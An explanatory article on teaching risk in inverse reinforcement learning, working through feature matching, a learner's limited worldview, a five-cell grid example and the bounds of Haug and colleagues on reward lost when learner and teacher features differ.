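# Teaching risk: when a learner's features cannot represent the teacher's reward

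## Learning a reward from demonstrations

In machine learning, teaching risk measures how badly a learner can do when it imitates a teacher faithfully but cannot perceive everything the teacher cares about. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) introduced it for a setting in which a teacher demonstrates a task and a learner, usually a machine, works out from the demonstrations how to act. Teacher and learner often describe the world in different terms, though most work on this setting assumes they use the same ones.

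Highway driving is an example. Researchers train driving programs on the paths of cars filmed by drones. The recordings give each car's position and speed but not its tail lights, which human drivers watch. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) reduces the case to a toy model with yes-or-no variables, where the right action depends on the traffic and the light together. The human driver always acts correctly and earns a reward of 1. But to anyone who sees only the traffic, the driver's choices look like coin flips. A program that copies them as coin flips reproduces the recorded behaviour perfectly but earns 0.5 on average.

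Whether a missing signal hurts a learner depends on whether its remaining sensors carry the same information. In an example from *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022), the driver hears car horns but the learner has only cameras. (Real self-driving cars can have microphones too; Waymo (2026) describes external ones that pick up sirens.) The positions of the surrounding cars determine the horn, so a learner with cameras on all sides can infer the horn and match the driver exactly. Without the side cameras, its reward drops to 0.5, whatever policy it follows.

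There is also evidence from CARLA, a less artificial driving simulator. Programs for CARLA commonly learn by copying an expert program that reads the simulator's exact state, while the student relies on cameras and other sensors. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, rebuilt the expert so that it no longer reacted to things outside the student's view and drove more cautiously where the student would see poorly. The student's driving score on a benchmark of 2-kilometre routes rose from 22.5 to 34.1, while the expert's own score stayed the same. On a second benchmark, with much shorter routes, the student gained only 1.4 points. These results show that a student can learn much more from one expert than from another that drives equally well. Because the two changes were made together, the results do not isolate the effect of the expert reacting to objects the student could not see.

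### States, policies and features

The standard model for such tasks is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward for each state, and the probability of each possible next state after the agent takes an action. "Markov" means these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy gives, for each state, the probability of taking each action.

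The model discounts later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts about 35% as much as an immediate one, and a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 10. The return of a policy π, written R(π), is its expected total discounted reward.

Writing down the reward itself is the hard part. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remarked that they could drive competently but could not confidently state the reward for driving well, since it trades off following distance, speed, lane, pedestrians and more. They assumed only its general form. A vector φ(s) lists k features of the state s, numbers such as whether the car has just hit something or is in the middle lane, and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

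R(s) = ⟨w*, φ(s)⟩

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The vector w* holds the reward weights. Haug and colleagues fix its length at one without loss of generality, because multiplying all rewards by the same positive factor doesn't change the ranking of policies.

Assuming that the reward is linear in the features need not be restrictive. Abbeel and Ng point out that a list with a separate feature for every combination of state and action can express any reward. The restriction comes from choosing a particular, shorter list.

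Under this assumption the return takes a very simple form. Define the feature expectations μ(π) as the expected discounted total of each feature when the agent follows π. Then

R(π) = E[Σ γ^t ⟨w*, φ(s_t)⟩] = ⟨w*, E[Σ γ^t φ(s_t)]⟩ = ⟨w*, μ(π)⟩

The middle step holds because a weighted sum with fixed weights can move outside a total and an average. A policy's return depends on only k numbers, even if the policy prescribes behaviour in millions of states. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) connects these numbers to successor features, which let a program transfer knowledge between tasks when the weights change but the environment stays the same.

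### Matching the teacher's features

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for a good policy. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the appeal of learning a reward with the example of a driver who crosses a city quickly. A program that copies the driver's turns has no turn to copy at a junction the driver never visited, but one that has learned the driver's preference for fast roads with few stop signs can plan its own route.

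The trouble is that behaviour never pins the reward down. If every state is worth zero, every policy is optimal, so a reward of zero everywhere "explains" any demonstration. Abbeel and Ng got round this by giving up on recovering the reward. Their learner looks for a policy whose feature expectations come close to the teacher's, which is feature matching, and their algorithm does it in a loop:

1. Start from an arbitrary policy.
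2. Find the weights, of length at most one, under which the teacher beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Compute the best policy for those weights and add it to the collection.
4. Repeat until the widest margin is no more than a chosen tolerance ε.

The learner then mixes the collected policies. At the start of each run, it draws one at random, with probabilities chosen so that the average feature expectations are within ε of the teacher's.

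Closeness in features is enough because of a short calculation. Write μ_T for the teacher's feature expectations and μ_L for the learner's. Then

|R(π_T) − R(π_L)| = |⟨w*, μ_T − μ_L⟩| ≤ ‖w*‖ · ‖μ_T − μ_L‖ ≤ 1 · ε = ε

The double bars denote length. The first inequality holds because an inner product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths (Cauchy–Schwarz). So a learner that matches the teacher within ε earns at most ε less true reward than the teacher. The learner doesn't need to know w*, because the argument works for every weight vector of length one. The teacher doesn't have to be optimal either, since the learner only ends up doing about as well as the teacher.

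In practice the learner has to estimate μ_T from a finite number of demonstrations. For features between 0 and 1, Abbeel and Ng proved that 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · ln(2k/δ) demonstrations suffice to achieve the guarantee with probability 1 − δ. With three features, γ = 0.9, a tolerance of 1 and 95% confidence, that comes to about 2,900. This is a worst-case figure, and their driving simulator experiment needed far less data. One author drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm reproduced each style recognisably. In the style that aimed to hit as many cars as possible, the collision feature averaged 0.117 in the demonstration and 0.133 in the learned policy. The experiment is evidence that features can be matched from little data, but it does not test the guarantee because it had no true reward to score against.

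Many policies can match the same feature expectations. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) proposed choosing, among all distributions over paths that match the teacher's feature expectations, the one with maximum entropy, because it adds no assumptions beyond the match. When actions have certain outcomes, this makes the probability of a path proportional to e raised to the path's total reward. Paths with equal reward are then equally likely, and a path's probability increases exponentially with its reward. Training adjusts the reward weights by the difference between the demonstrated feature counts and the expected counts under the model, and stops when the difference reaches zero.

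They tested it on GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles, with 22 features such as road type, speed and kind of turn. For trips held back from training, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest road. That is a modest improvement in prediction, and it doesn't show whether the predicted routes would have satisfied the drivers.

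When teacher and learner share all their features, every policy that matches the teacher's feature expectations earns the same return, because μ_L = μ_T implies ⟨w*, μ_L⟩ = ⟨w*, μ_T⟩. Maximum entropy makes the answer unique and the predictions better, but any other rule for breaking ties would be just as safe, provided the features are shared.

### What the learner perceives

Haug and colleagues describe the mismatch with a matrix A, the learner's worldview. When the teacher sees the feature vector φ(s) of a state s, the learner sees Aφ(s). Because A is linear, the learner sees the feature expectations μ(π) of a policy π as Aμ(π).

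In the tail-light example, the learner could not respond to the light at all. In the model of Haug and colleagues, the learner's policy may still treat every state differently, but the learner lacks part of the description of what makes a state good or bad. It is more like a route planner for a delivery van that always tracks which street the van is on but has an incomplete map of what is on each street.

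Suppose the dispatcher, as teacher, cares about three features of a street: whether it is fast, whether it has shops, and whether it has a school. The reward weights are w* = (2/3, 1/3, −2/3), a vector of length one. The planner's map marks fast roads and shops but no schools, so its worldview has two rows:

A = [1 0 0; 0 1 0]

A fast street with a school and no shops has features (1, 0, 1), and the planner registers (1, 0). Two policies with feature expectations (6, 3, 0) and (6, 3, 4) both look like (6, 3) to the planner. They differ by (0, 0, 4), which A maps to zero. The set of all changes that A maps to zero is the kernel of the worldview. Here it contains every vector (0, 0, c), which represents a change in exposure to schools with everything else the same.

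The row space of A contains every vector formed by scaling and adding the rows of A. Here these are the vectors (a, b, 0), which are exactly the reward weights the planner can express. It can assign any weights to fast roads and shops, but the weight on schools is always zero.

Kernel and row space are always at right angles, and together they fill the whole space, so any vector splits in just one way into a part from each. Taking one of these parts is orthogonal projection. It works like a shadow cast straight down onto a floor, which lies at the point of the floor nearest to the object. For the dispatcher's weights the split is

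(2/3, 1/3, −2/3) = (2/3, 1/3, 0) + (0, 0, −2/3)

with the expressible part first and the invisible part second. Their lengths are about 0.745 and 0.667, and the squares, 5/9 and 4/9, add up to one as Pythagoras requires. The length of the invisible part is what Haug and colleagues call the teaching risk.

In this example the kernel is just a missing feature, which is the easy case. Suppose instead that the map uses a single symbol for both shops and schools. The second row of A becomes (0, 1, 1), and the kernel now consists of multiples of (0, 1, −1), because replacing a shop with a school leaves the map unchanged. The weights split into (2/3, −1/6, −1/6), which the planner can express, and (0, 1/2, −1/2), which it cannot. Both parts have length 0.707. This map includes schools, but it hides slightly more of the reward than the map that leaves them out, because it uses the same symbol for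 something the dispatcher wants and something the dispatcher wants to avoid.

If A is the identity matrix, the learner perceives everything and needs only demonstrations of the best policy. With any other worldview, the learner can check only that ‖A(μ_T − μ_L)‖ is small, but the guarantee requires ‖μ_T − μ_L‖ to be small. For example, the two policies that both look like (6, 3) on the map without schools have a perceived distance of 0 and a true distance of 4. Abbeel and Ng considered rewards that their features could not quite express, and found that the extra loss is at most on the order of the largest amount of reward the features miss in any state. This bound is reassuring when that amount is small, but the map without schools misses as much as 2/3 per step, which at γ = 0.9 can add up to 6.7 in a problem where no policy can earn more than 10.

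## How a learner can match every demonstration and still act badly

The guarantee behind feature matching assumes that the teacher and learner use the same features. Haug and colleagues use an example small enough to work through by hand to show how badly the guarantee can fail when the features differ.

The world is a row of five cells. At each step the agent must move one cell left or right, and from an end cell it can only move inward. Moves always succeed, and the agent is equally likely to start in any cell. Each cell has its own feature, which is 1 when the agent is in that cell and 0 otherwise, so the feature expectations are the discounted numbers of visits to the cells. The raw reward weights, from left to right, are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Dividing them by 1.58 would scale the vector to length one without changing any of the comparisons below. The discount factor is 0.9.

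The learner perceives only the middle cell, so its worldview is the single row

A = [0 0 1 0 0]

The learner knows how the moves work, and its policy can prescribe a different move in each cell. But it can compare its behavior with the teacher's only by how often each visits the middle cell. Since that cell has no reward, the entire reward is hidden from the learner, and the teaching risk is 1, the highest possible value.

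### The best policy and its mirror image

The best policy moves right until it reaches cell 5 and then alternates between cells 5 and 4. Starting from cell 5, it collects

1 + 0.9 · 0.5 + 0.9² · 1 + 0.9³ · 0.5 + …

Each visit to cell 5 and the following visit to cell 4 together contribute 1 + 0.45 = 1.45. The next such pair comes two steps later, so it counts 0.81 times as much. The total is a geometric sum:

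1.45 · (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = 1.45 / (1 − 0.81) = 7.63

The return from cell 4 is (0.5 + 0.9) / 0.19 = 7.37, calculated in the same way. For the other cells, the return is the cell's reward plus 0.9 times the return from the next cell. For example, the return from cell 3 is 0 + 0.9 · 7.37 = 6.63.

| Starting cell | Cells visited | Return | Discounted visits to the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 4, 5, … | 3.92 | 0.81 |
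| 2 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 4, 5, … | 5.47 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 3, 4, 5, 4, 5, … | 6.63 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 4, 5, 4, 5, … | 7.37 | 0 |
| 5 | 5, 4, 5, 4, … | 7.63 | 0 |
| Average | | 6.20 | 0.542 |

Now reflect the policy. Its mirror image moves left until it reaches cell 1 and then alternates between cells 1 and 2. The feature expectations of the two policies are

best policy: (0.200, 0.380, 0.542, 4.567, 4.311)

mirror image: (4.311, 4.567, 0.542, 0.380, 0.200)

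The learner sees only the third entry, which is 0.542 in both cases, so it cannot distinguish the mirror image from the demonstrated policy. The mirror image earns −6.20, the lowest reward possible in this world, because the reflection of any worse policy would earn more than the optimal 6.20. The learner can therefore match the best possible teacher on everything it sees and still behave as badly as possible. Haug and colleagues note that the mirror image is the only other deterministic policy that matches. A deterministic policy always makes the same move in the same cell.

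If the learner could see which cell the teacher was in at each step, it would earn 6.20 by copying the teacher's moves, because the demonstrations start in every cell and so show the right move everywhere. The example therefore shows a weakness of feature matching, not of learning from demonstrations in general. It applies to a learner that knows the demonstrations only through its own features, or that uses them only to infer what is worth pursuing.

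### Demonstrations with a less harmful worst case

The teacher can choose what to demonstrate but cannot control which of the policies that match the demonstrations the learner adopts. Haug and colleagues compare demonstrations by how the worst matching policy performs.

Their alternative demonstration heads for the middle cell as quickly as possible and then alternates between cells 3 and 4. From cell 3 it earns 0.45 / 0.19 = 2.37, and its average over all starting cells is 2.09, about a third of what the best policy earns. The middle cell receives 4.65 discounted visits, the most any policy can achieve. To match this number, the learner must also go straight to the middle and return there every second step. It can choose only whether to step right or left in between. If it always steps left, it alternates between cells 3 and 2 and earns −2.09.

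The worse behaviour is therefore the safer one to demonstrate, because a learner that matches it earns at least −2.09, while one that matches the better behaviour can earn as little as −6.20. Haug and colleagues give only the ordering of these returns, but the numbers follow from their set-up.

A teacher can do better still by demonstrating a policy that never enters the middle cell. This policy is not in the paper, and the figures for it are a separate calculation. It goes left from cell 2 and right from cell 4, so it stays on whichever side it starts. If it starts in the middle, it leaves to the right. The returns from starting in cells 1 and 2 are −7.63 and −7.37, which cancel the 7.63 and 7.37 from cells 5 and 4. Starting in the middle is worth 0.9 · 7.37 = 6.63 and happens one time in five, so the policy's return is 6.63 / 5 = 1.33.

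The learner sees 0.2 visits to the middle cell, all from runs that start there. To match that, it must never enter the middle from another cell. It can choose only which way to leave when it starts there, and leaving to the left gives −1.33.

Cells 2, 3 and 4 each allow two moves, so there are eight deterministic policies in four mirror-image pairs. The table lists the better policy of each pair as the demonstration. In the last column, the learner may also draw one of several policies at random at the start of each run, as Abbeel and Ng's learner does.

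| Demonstrated policy | Visits to the middle | Its return | Worst deterministic match | Worst match with mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go right, then alternate between 5 and 4 | 0.54 | 6.20 | −6.20 | −6.20 |
| Go to the middle, then alternate between 3 and 4 | 4.65 | 2.09 | −2.09 | −2.09 |
| Never enter the middle, leave it to the right | 0.20 | 1.33 | −1.33 | −1.33 |
| From 4 or 5, alternate between them; otherwise alternate between 2 and 3 | 2.85 | 1.33 | −1.33 | −3.89 |

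The demonstration in the last row looks as safe as staying out of the middle only when judged against deterministic policies. A learner that mixes policies can also reach 2.85 visits, but earn −3.89, by alternating between cells 2 and 3 in 56% of runs and heading for the left end in the other 44%.

### Why no demonstration can do better

The teacher has far more than eight options, since it can also randomise its moves. None of them improves on −1.33.

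The learner sees only one number from a demonstration, the visit count m. W(m) denotes the lowest return among all policies, including mixtures, that visit the middle m times. The teacher wants the m that maximizes W(m).

Take two visit counts m₁ and m₂, and let the learner toss a biased coin at the start of each run. With probability p it follows the worst policy for m₁, and otherwise the worst policy for m₂. As Abbeel and Ng point out, the feature expectations of such a mixture are the weighted average of the two policies' feature expectations. Its visit count is therefore pm₁ + (1−p)m₂, and its return is pW(m₁) + (1−p)W(m₂). The worst policy for that visit count does at least as badly as this mixture, so

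W(pm₁ + (1−p)m₂) ≤ pW(m₁) + (1−p)W(m₂)

This is the definition of a convex function, one whose graph between any two points never rises above the straight line joining them. A linear program minimises a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. TTIC's *Lecture 3* (2026), from an optimisation course at a computer science institute in Chicago, proves that the lowest achievable value of that sum is a convex function of the constraints' required levels. Finding the worst matching policy is a linear program. Its unknowns are the discounted numbers of times the agent makes each move in each cell, and m is one of the required levels.

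Because W is convex, it reaches its maximum at either the smallest or the largest possible visit count, 0.2 or 4.65. The calculations above give W(0.2) = −1.33 and W(4.65) = −2.09, so the highest worst case is −1.33, which the teacher obtains by staying out of the middle. Between the ends, W falls to its minimum of −6.20 at m = 0.542, which happens to be the best policy's visit count, and then rises by exactly one unit of return per extra visit.

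Symmetry alone rules out any guarantee that a learner who matches the demonstration will earn a positive reward. Reflecting a policy exchanges cells 1 and 5, cells 2 and 4, and left and right. This leaves the starting distribution, the rules for moving and the number of visits to the middle unchanged, but it changes the sign of every reward. If the teacher demonstrates a policy π, its reflection therefore matches the demonstration and earns −R(π). One of R(π) and −R(π) is at most zero, so the worst policy that matches the demonstration earns at most zero.

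Demonstrating a policy that earns zero does not guarantee that the learner will earn zero, either. Suppose the teacher tosses a fair coin whenever it has a choice of moves. This policy is its own reflection and earns zero, but it visits the middle 2.43 times, and the learner can match that count with another policy that earns −4.32.

Because of the symmetry, safer demonstrations also limit how well the learner can do. For a given visit count, the possible returns form an interval centred on zero, from W(m) to −W(m), and the teacher's choice of demonstration sets only its width. Staying out of the middle raises the worst outcome from −6.20 to −1.33 and lowers the best from 6.20 to 1.33. This helps a teacher who fears the worst match, but one who expects the learner to be equally likely to pick either of two mirror-image policies gains nothing on average.

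### What a learner without bad luck would do

A worst case assumes that the learner picks the most harmful matching policy, although it has no reason to prefer that one. The maximum entropy learner of Ziebart and colleagues chooses by a definite rule, which in the five-cell world always gives a return of exactly zero.

Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the version of the method that suits discounted problems. The learner here has one weight to adjust, a reward θ for being in the middle cell. For a given θ, its policy follows from these equations, in which r(s) is θ in the middle and 0 elsewhere, and s′ is the cell that move a leads to:

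Q(s, a) = r(s) + 0.9 · V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

The sum runs over the moves available in cell s. The policy favours moves with a higher Q but gives every move some probability. Gleave and Toyer explain that the equations have exactly one solution when the discount factor is below 1. Reflecting the row of cells leaves the equations unchanged, so the solution must be symmetric. The learner therefore goes left or right from the middle cell with equal probability, and enters it equally often from cell 2 and cell 4. The learner's return equals its own negative, so it must be zero.

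Training adjusts θ until the learner's visit count matches the one in the demonstrations. If q is the probability of stepping into the middle from cell 2 or 4, the learner's visit count is 0.2 + 4.45q. Demonstrations of the best policy have 0.542 visits, and matching them requires q = 0.077 and θ = −3.46. The learner therefore infers that the teacher strongly dislikes the middle cell, although the teacher is indifferent to it, because the learner's one feature allows no other explanation. The resulting policy mostly stays on the side where it starts. It earns 5.28 when it starts in cell 4 and 5.75 when it starts in cell 5, loses the same amounts from cells 2 and 1, and averages zero.

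The other demonstrations produce the same average. Those with the fewest or the most visits push θ towards minus or plus infinity respectively, but the learner still makes a 50/50 choice in the middle. The teacher's choice of demonstration therefore makes no difference to this learner's return.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm is less predictable. Suppose it receives demonstrations of the best policy and starts from a policy that tosses a fair coin for every move. The coin-tossing policy visits the middle too often, so the algorithm gives the middle a negative weight and computes the best policy for that weight, which stays out of the middle. It then mixes the two policies, with 15% on coin-tossing, to reach 0.542 visits to the middle. When the agent starts in the middle, leaving to the left or right looks equally good. The final policy earns 1.12 if the planning software breaks this tie to the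 right, and −1.12 if it breaks it to the left, perhaps because left comes first in its list of moves. If the algorithm's arbitrary first policy happens to be the mirror image of the best one, it finds a perfect match, stops immediately and earns −6.20.

The worst case is possible, but these learners usually score well above it, though still well below the teacher's 6.20. The maximum entropy learner's score of exactly zero depends on the perfect symmetry of this world, so one shouldn't expect it in other worlds.

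### When the best behaviour is a poor demonstration

An expert who simply acts optimally is not always the best teacher, even if the learner perceives every feature. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves this by treating teaching as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it is.

One example is a small factory where a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. If θ = 0.49, the human slightly prefers staples. A human acting as an expert makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects expert behaviour learns only that staples are better, guesses that they are much better, and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead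 makes one item of each kind, the pair is worth 1.00, but the robot infers that the two kinds are about equally good and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses 0.02 on the human's items but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

The same effect appeared in simulated navigation on a grid. The expert's demonstration went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. An instructive demonstration, designed for teaching, visited both rewarding areas. Across 500 random rewards, with either 3 or 10 features, robots using maximum entropy learning lost less reward after instructive demonstrations than after expert ones.

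In those experiments the robot knew all the features the reward depended on, so it could learn more about their weights from a better demonstration. In the five-cell world the learner cannot find out from any demonstration whether right is better than left, because every possible visit count is equally compatible with both. The teacher can only choose a count that limits the harm the learner can do. If the learner matches only visits to the middle cell, its return can still be −1.33 after the best-chosen demonstration, when the teacher could have earned 6.20. Later work also fits teaching to the learner's limits. *Learner-aware Teaching* (2019) adapts demonstrations to a learner's preferences and constraints, and in *RAIL* (2026), Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork train a teacher to act only on information that its student can also obtain.

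## Teaching risk: the definition and the bound on lost reward

The learner in the five-cell world can lose everything because its single feature carries none of the reward. The delivery planner whose map omits schools is better placed, since it can still favour fast roads and shops. Teaching risk puts such cases on one scale from 0 to 1. For a worldview A and reward weights w* of length one, Haug and colleagues define it as

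ρ(A; w*) = max ⟨w*, v⟩, over all v in the kernel of A with ‖v‖ ≤ 1

A vector v in the kernel is a change in the teacher's features that the learner cannot see, and ⟨w*, v⟩ is the reward that the change adds. Teaching risk is the most reward that an invisible change of length one can add. It is also the most that such a change can take away, because −v is in the kernel whenever v is. The definition limits the length of v because doubling a change doubles its effect on the reward, so without a limit the maximum would be infinite if any invisible change affected the reward.

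### A length and an angle

In the planner example, teaching risk was the length of the invisible part of w*. The definition gives the same number. Split the weights as w* = h + e, with the hidden part h in the kernel and the expressible part e in the row space. Since e is at right angles to every v in the kernel,

⟨w*, v⟩ = ⟨h, v⟩ + ⟨e, v⟩ = ⟨h, v⟩ ≤ ‖h‖ · ‖v‖ ≤ ‖h‖

So no permitted v gives more than ‖h‖. When h is nonzero, v = h/‖h‖ attains this maximum. If h is zero, no invisible change affects the reward, and the maximum is zero.

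Teaching risk ρ is also the cosine of the angle between w* and the kernel. The inner product of two unit vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, and the cosine grows as the angle shrinks, so the maximum is reached at the invisible direction closest to w*. The reward is entirely hidden when the angle between w* and the kernel is 0° and entirely visible when it is 90°.

The teaching risk is zero exactly when w* lies in the row space, because the learner can then write the true reward as a weighted sum of what it perceives, even if it doesn't perceive every feature. Suppose the planner's map showed a single desirability score for each street, computed with the dispatcher's own weights. The planner's teaching risk would be zero even though it could not tell a school from a slow road.

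A low teaching risk is hard to reach because the squares of the hidden and expressible lengths add up to one. If 100 features matter equally, each has weight 0.1, and a learner that perceives 50 of them has a teaching risk of 0.71. The risk is still 0.32 with 90 features and 0.1 with 99.

### Calculating it in the five-cell world

Scaled to length one, the reward weights of the five-cell world are

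w* = (−0.632, −0.316, 0, 0.316, 0.632)

and their squares are 0.4, 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.4. When the learner perceives some cells exactly and the others not at all, the hidden part consists of the entries for the unseen cells. A learner that sees only cell 5 misses 0.4 + 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.6 of the squared length, so its teaching risk is √0.6 = 0.775.

The table also includes three learners with a single sensor that responds to several cells.

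| What the learner perceives | Hidden part of w* | Teaching risk | Angle to the kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 3 | (−0.632, −0.316, 0, 0.316, 0.632) | 1 | 0° |
| Cell 5 | (−0.632, −0.316, 0, 0.316, 0) | 0.775 | 39° |
| Cells 1 and 5 | (0, −0.316, 0, 0.316, 0) | 0.447 | 63° |
| A sensor that reads 1 in either end cell | (−0.632, −0.316, 0, 0.316, 0.632) | 1 | 0° |
| A sensor that reads −1 in cell 1 and 1 in cell 5 | (0, −0.316, 0, 0.316, 0) | 0.447 | 63° |
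| A sensor that reads −1 on the left, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right | (−0.158, 0.158, 0, −0.158, 0.158) | 0.316 | 72° |

The number of features matters less than their direction. A sensor that detects the end cells without telling them apart is as useless as one that detects the middle, although the end cells carry 80% of the squared weight. A sensor that only tells left from right hides the difference between an end cell and its neighbour, but it still hides less than an exact view of both end cells.

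For sensors that mix features, the hidden part is what remains after a least-squares fit. One finds the weighted sum of the rows of A that comes closest to w* and subtracts it:

h = w* − A⁺A w*

Here A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A, a standard substitute for the inverse for matrices that don't have one. For the left-right sensor, the best fit is 0.474 times the row (−1, −1, 0, 1, 1), and subtracting it gives the last line of the table.

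Haug and colleagues describe another way to calculate the teaching risk. They remove from the kernel every direction that leaves the reward unchanged. Unless the risk is zero, exactly one line remains, and the risk is the inner product of w* with the unit vector along that line.

Both methods need only the kernel and w*, so changing a sensor's units or replacing two sensor readings with their sum and difference does not affect the teaching risk. The learner cannot calculate the risk because it does not know w*. Haug and colleagues have the teacher calculate it, and assume that the teacher knows both the reward and the learner's worldview.

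### When the match is perfect

Suppose the learner has found a policy that matches the teacher's exactly in its own view, and let d = μ_T − μ_L be the difference between their true feature expectations. A perfect match means Ad = 0, so d lies in the kernel. If d is not zero, d/‖d‖ is one of the vectors over which the definition takes its maximum, and so is −d/‖d‖. Therefore

|R(π_T) − R(π_L)| = |⟨w*, d⟩| ≤ ρ(A; w*) · ‖d‖

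The bound holds for any teacher, optimal or not. It limits the difference in reward in both directions, so it also limits how far the learner can outdo a mediocre teacher.

The best policy of the five-cell world and its mirror image provide a check. For a learner that sees only cell 3, they match perfectly. Subtracting their feature expectations gives

d = (−4.111, −4.187, 0, 4.187, 4.111)

which has length 8.30. With a teaching risk of 1, the bound is 8.30. The true gap is 2 · 6.20 = 12.41 in raw rewards (before rounding the 6.20), or 7.85 after dividing by 1.58 to give the weights length one. The bound holds and is about 6% too high.

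The bound would be exact if d pointed in the same direction as the hidden part of the reward, which here is w* itself. The end cells have twice the weight of their neighbours, so the two policies would have to differ twice as much in their visits to the end cells. But the agent must move at every step, so it can't stay in an end cell. It spends about equal time in the end cell and its neighbour, which leaves an angle of 19° between d and w*.

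The teacher doesn't know ‖d‖ in advance, because it depends on which matching policy the learner will choose. Haug and colleagues replace it with the diameter of the set of feature expectations, diam μ(Π), which is the greatest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies. The worst-case gap, the largest loss relative to the teacher among all perfectly matching policies, is then at most ρ · diam μ(Π).

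The diameter in the five-cell world is 8.30, the distance between the feature expectations of the best policy and its mirror image. Comparing the eight deterministic policies is enough to find it, because every other policy's feature expectations are weighted averages of theirs. The guarantee limits the loss to 6.43 for a learner that sees cell 5, 3.71 for one that sees cells 1 and 5, and 2.62 for one with the left-right sensor. Returns in this world span only 7.85 in the same units, so the guarantee rules out no possible loss for the learner that sees only cell 3. The other three limits may be higher than the actual worst-case losses.

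In larger problems, the exact diameter may be too hard to compute, but a rough upper limit is easy to find. Abbeel and Ng use the fact that with k features between 0 and 1, the distance is at most √k/(1−γ). For the five-cell world, that is 22.4, nearly three times the true diameter. The limit also grows with patience, and raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes it ten times as large.

Teaching risk can't be interpreted without the diameter, because it depends on how the teacher scales the features. Suppose the dispatcher records a school as 10 instead of 1 and divides the weight on schools by 10, which leaves the reward of every street unchanged. For the map without schools, the teaching risk falls from 0.667 to 0.089 once the new weights are scaled to length one. The planner is no safer than before, and the diameter is larger because differences in exposure to schools are now ten times as large.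 Comparing two worldviews by their teaching risks makes sense only if the teacher's features and their scales stay the same.

### When the match is approximate

Learners rarely match exactly, if only because they see a finite number of demonstrations. Theorem 1 of Haug and colleagues covers this case. If ‖A(μ_T − μ_L)‖ < ε, then

|R(π_T) − R(π_L)| < ε/σ(A) + ρ(A; w*) · diam μ(Π)

The second term is the guarantee for perfect matching. The first accounts for errors that the learner could in principle see, and it depends on σ(A), the least that A stretches any vector of length one at right angles to the kernel:

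σ(A) = min ‖Av‖, over all v at right angles to the kernel with ‖v‖ = 1

The proof splits d = μ_T − μ_L, like the reward weights, into a hidden part d_h in the kernel and a visible part d_v in the row space.

1. By the triangle inequality, the gap |⟨w*, d⟩| is at most |⟨w*, d_v⟩| + |⟨w*, d_h⟩|.
2. Since A maps d_h to zero, Ad_v = Ad, which is shorter than ε.
3. By the definition of σ(A), ‖Ad_v‖ is at least σ(A) · ‖d_v‖. Hence ‖d_v‖ < ε/σ(A).
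4. As w* has length one, Cauchy–Schwarz gives |⟨w*, d_v⟩| ≤ ‖d_v‖ < ε/σ(A).
5. The definition of teaching risk gives |⟨w*, d_h⟩| ≤ ρ · ‖d_h‖. A part from an orthogonal split is never longer than the whole, so ‖d_h‖ ≤ ‖d‖ ≤ diam μ(Π).

Adding the last two results proves the theorem. When teacher and learner share all features, A is the identity, σ is 1 and ρ is 0. The bound then reduces to Abbeel and Ng's guarantee that the gap is at most ε.

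The bound in step 4 is slightly loose. The visible part of d is at right angles to h, so only the expressible part of w*, which has length √(1−ρ²), can affect ⟨w*, d_v⟩. We can therefore multiply the first term by √(1−ρ²). For the learner that sees only cell 3, this makes the first term zero, because the visible feature has nothing to do with the reward and matching it more closely doesn't help.

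σ(A) is the smallest non-zero singular value of A. A matrix maps the sphere of unit vectors to an ellipsoid, which may be flat in some directions, and the singular values are the lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes. The unit vectors that A maps to the half-axes are at right angles to one another. Those with non-zero singular values span the row space, so any unit vector v in the row space is a sum of them with coefficients whose squares add up to one. ‖Av‖² is therefore a weighted average of the squared non-zero singular values, and it is smallest when v is a vector that A maps to the shortest non-zero half-axis.

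When the learner perceives some features exactly and the others not at all, σ is 1. Suppose instead that the learner sees cell 5 at full strength and cell 1 at a tenth of full strength:

A = [0.1 0 0 0 0; 0 0 0 0 1]

The kernel is the same as for a clear view of both cells, so the teaching risk is still 0.447, but σ is now 0.1. A learner that matches the teacher within ε = 0.1 in its own view may be off by almost one discounted visit to cell 1, a loss of 0.63 in reward. The first term of the theorem's bound is 1, compared with 0.1 for a clear view. Amplifying all the sensors equally would not help, since it would increase the perceived errors and σ by the same factor. Nearly parallel features also make σ small.

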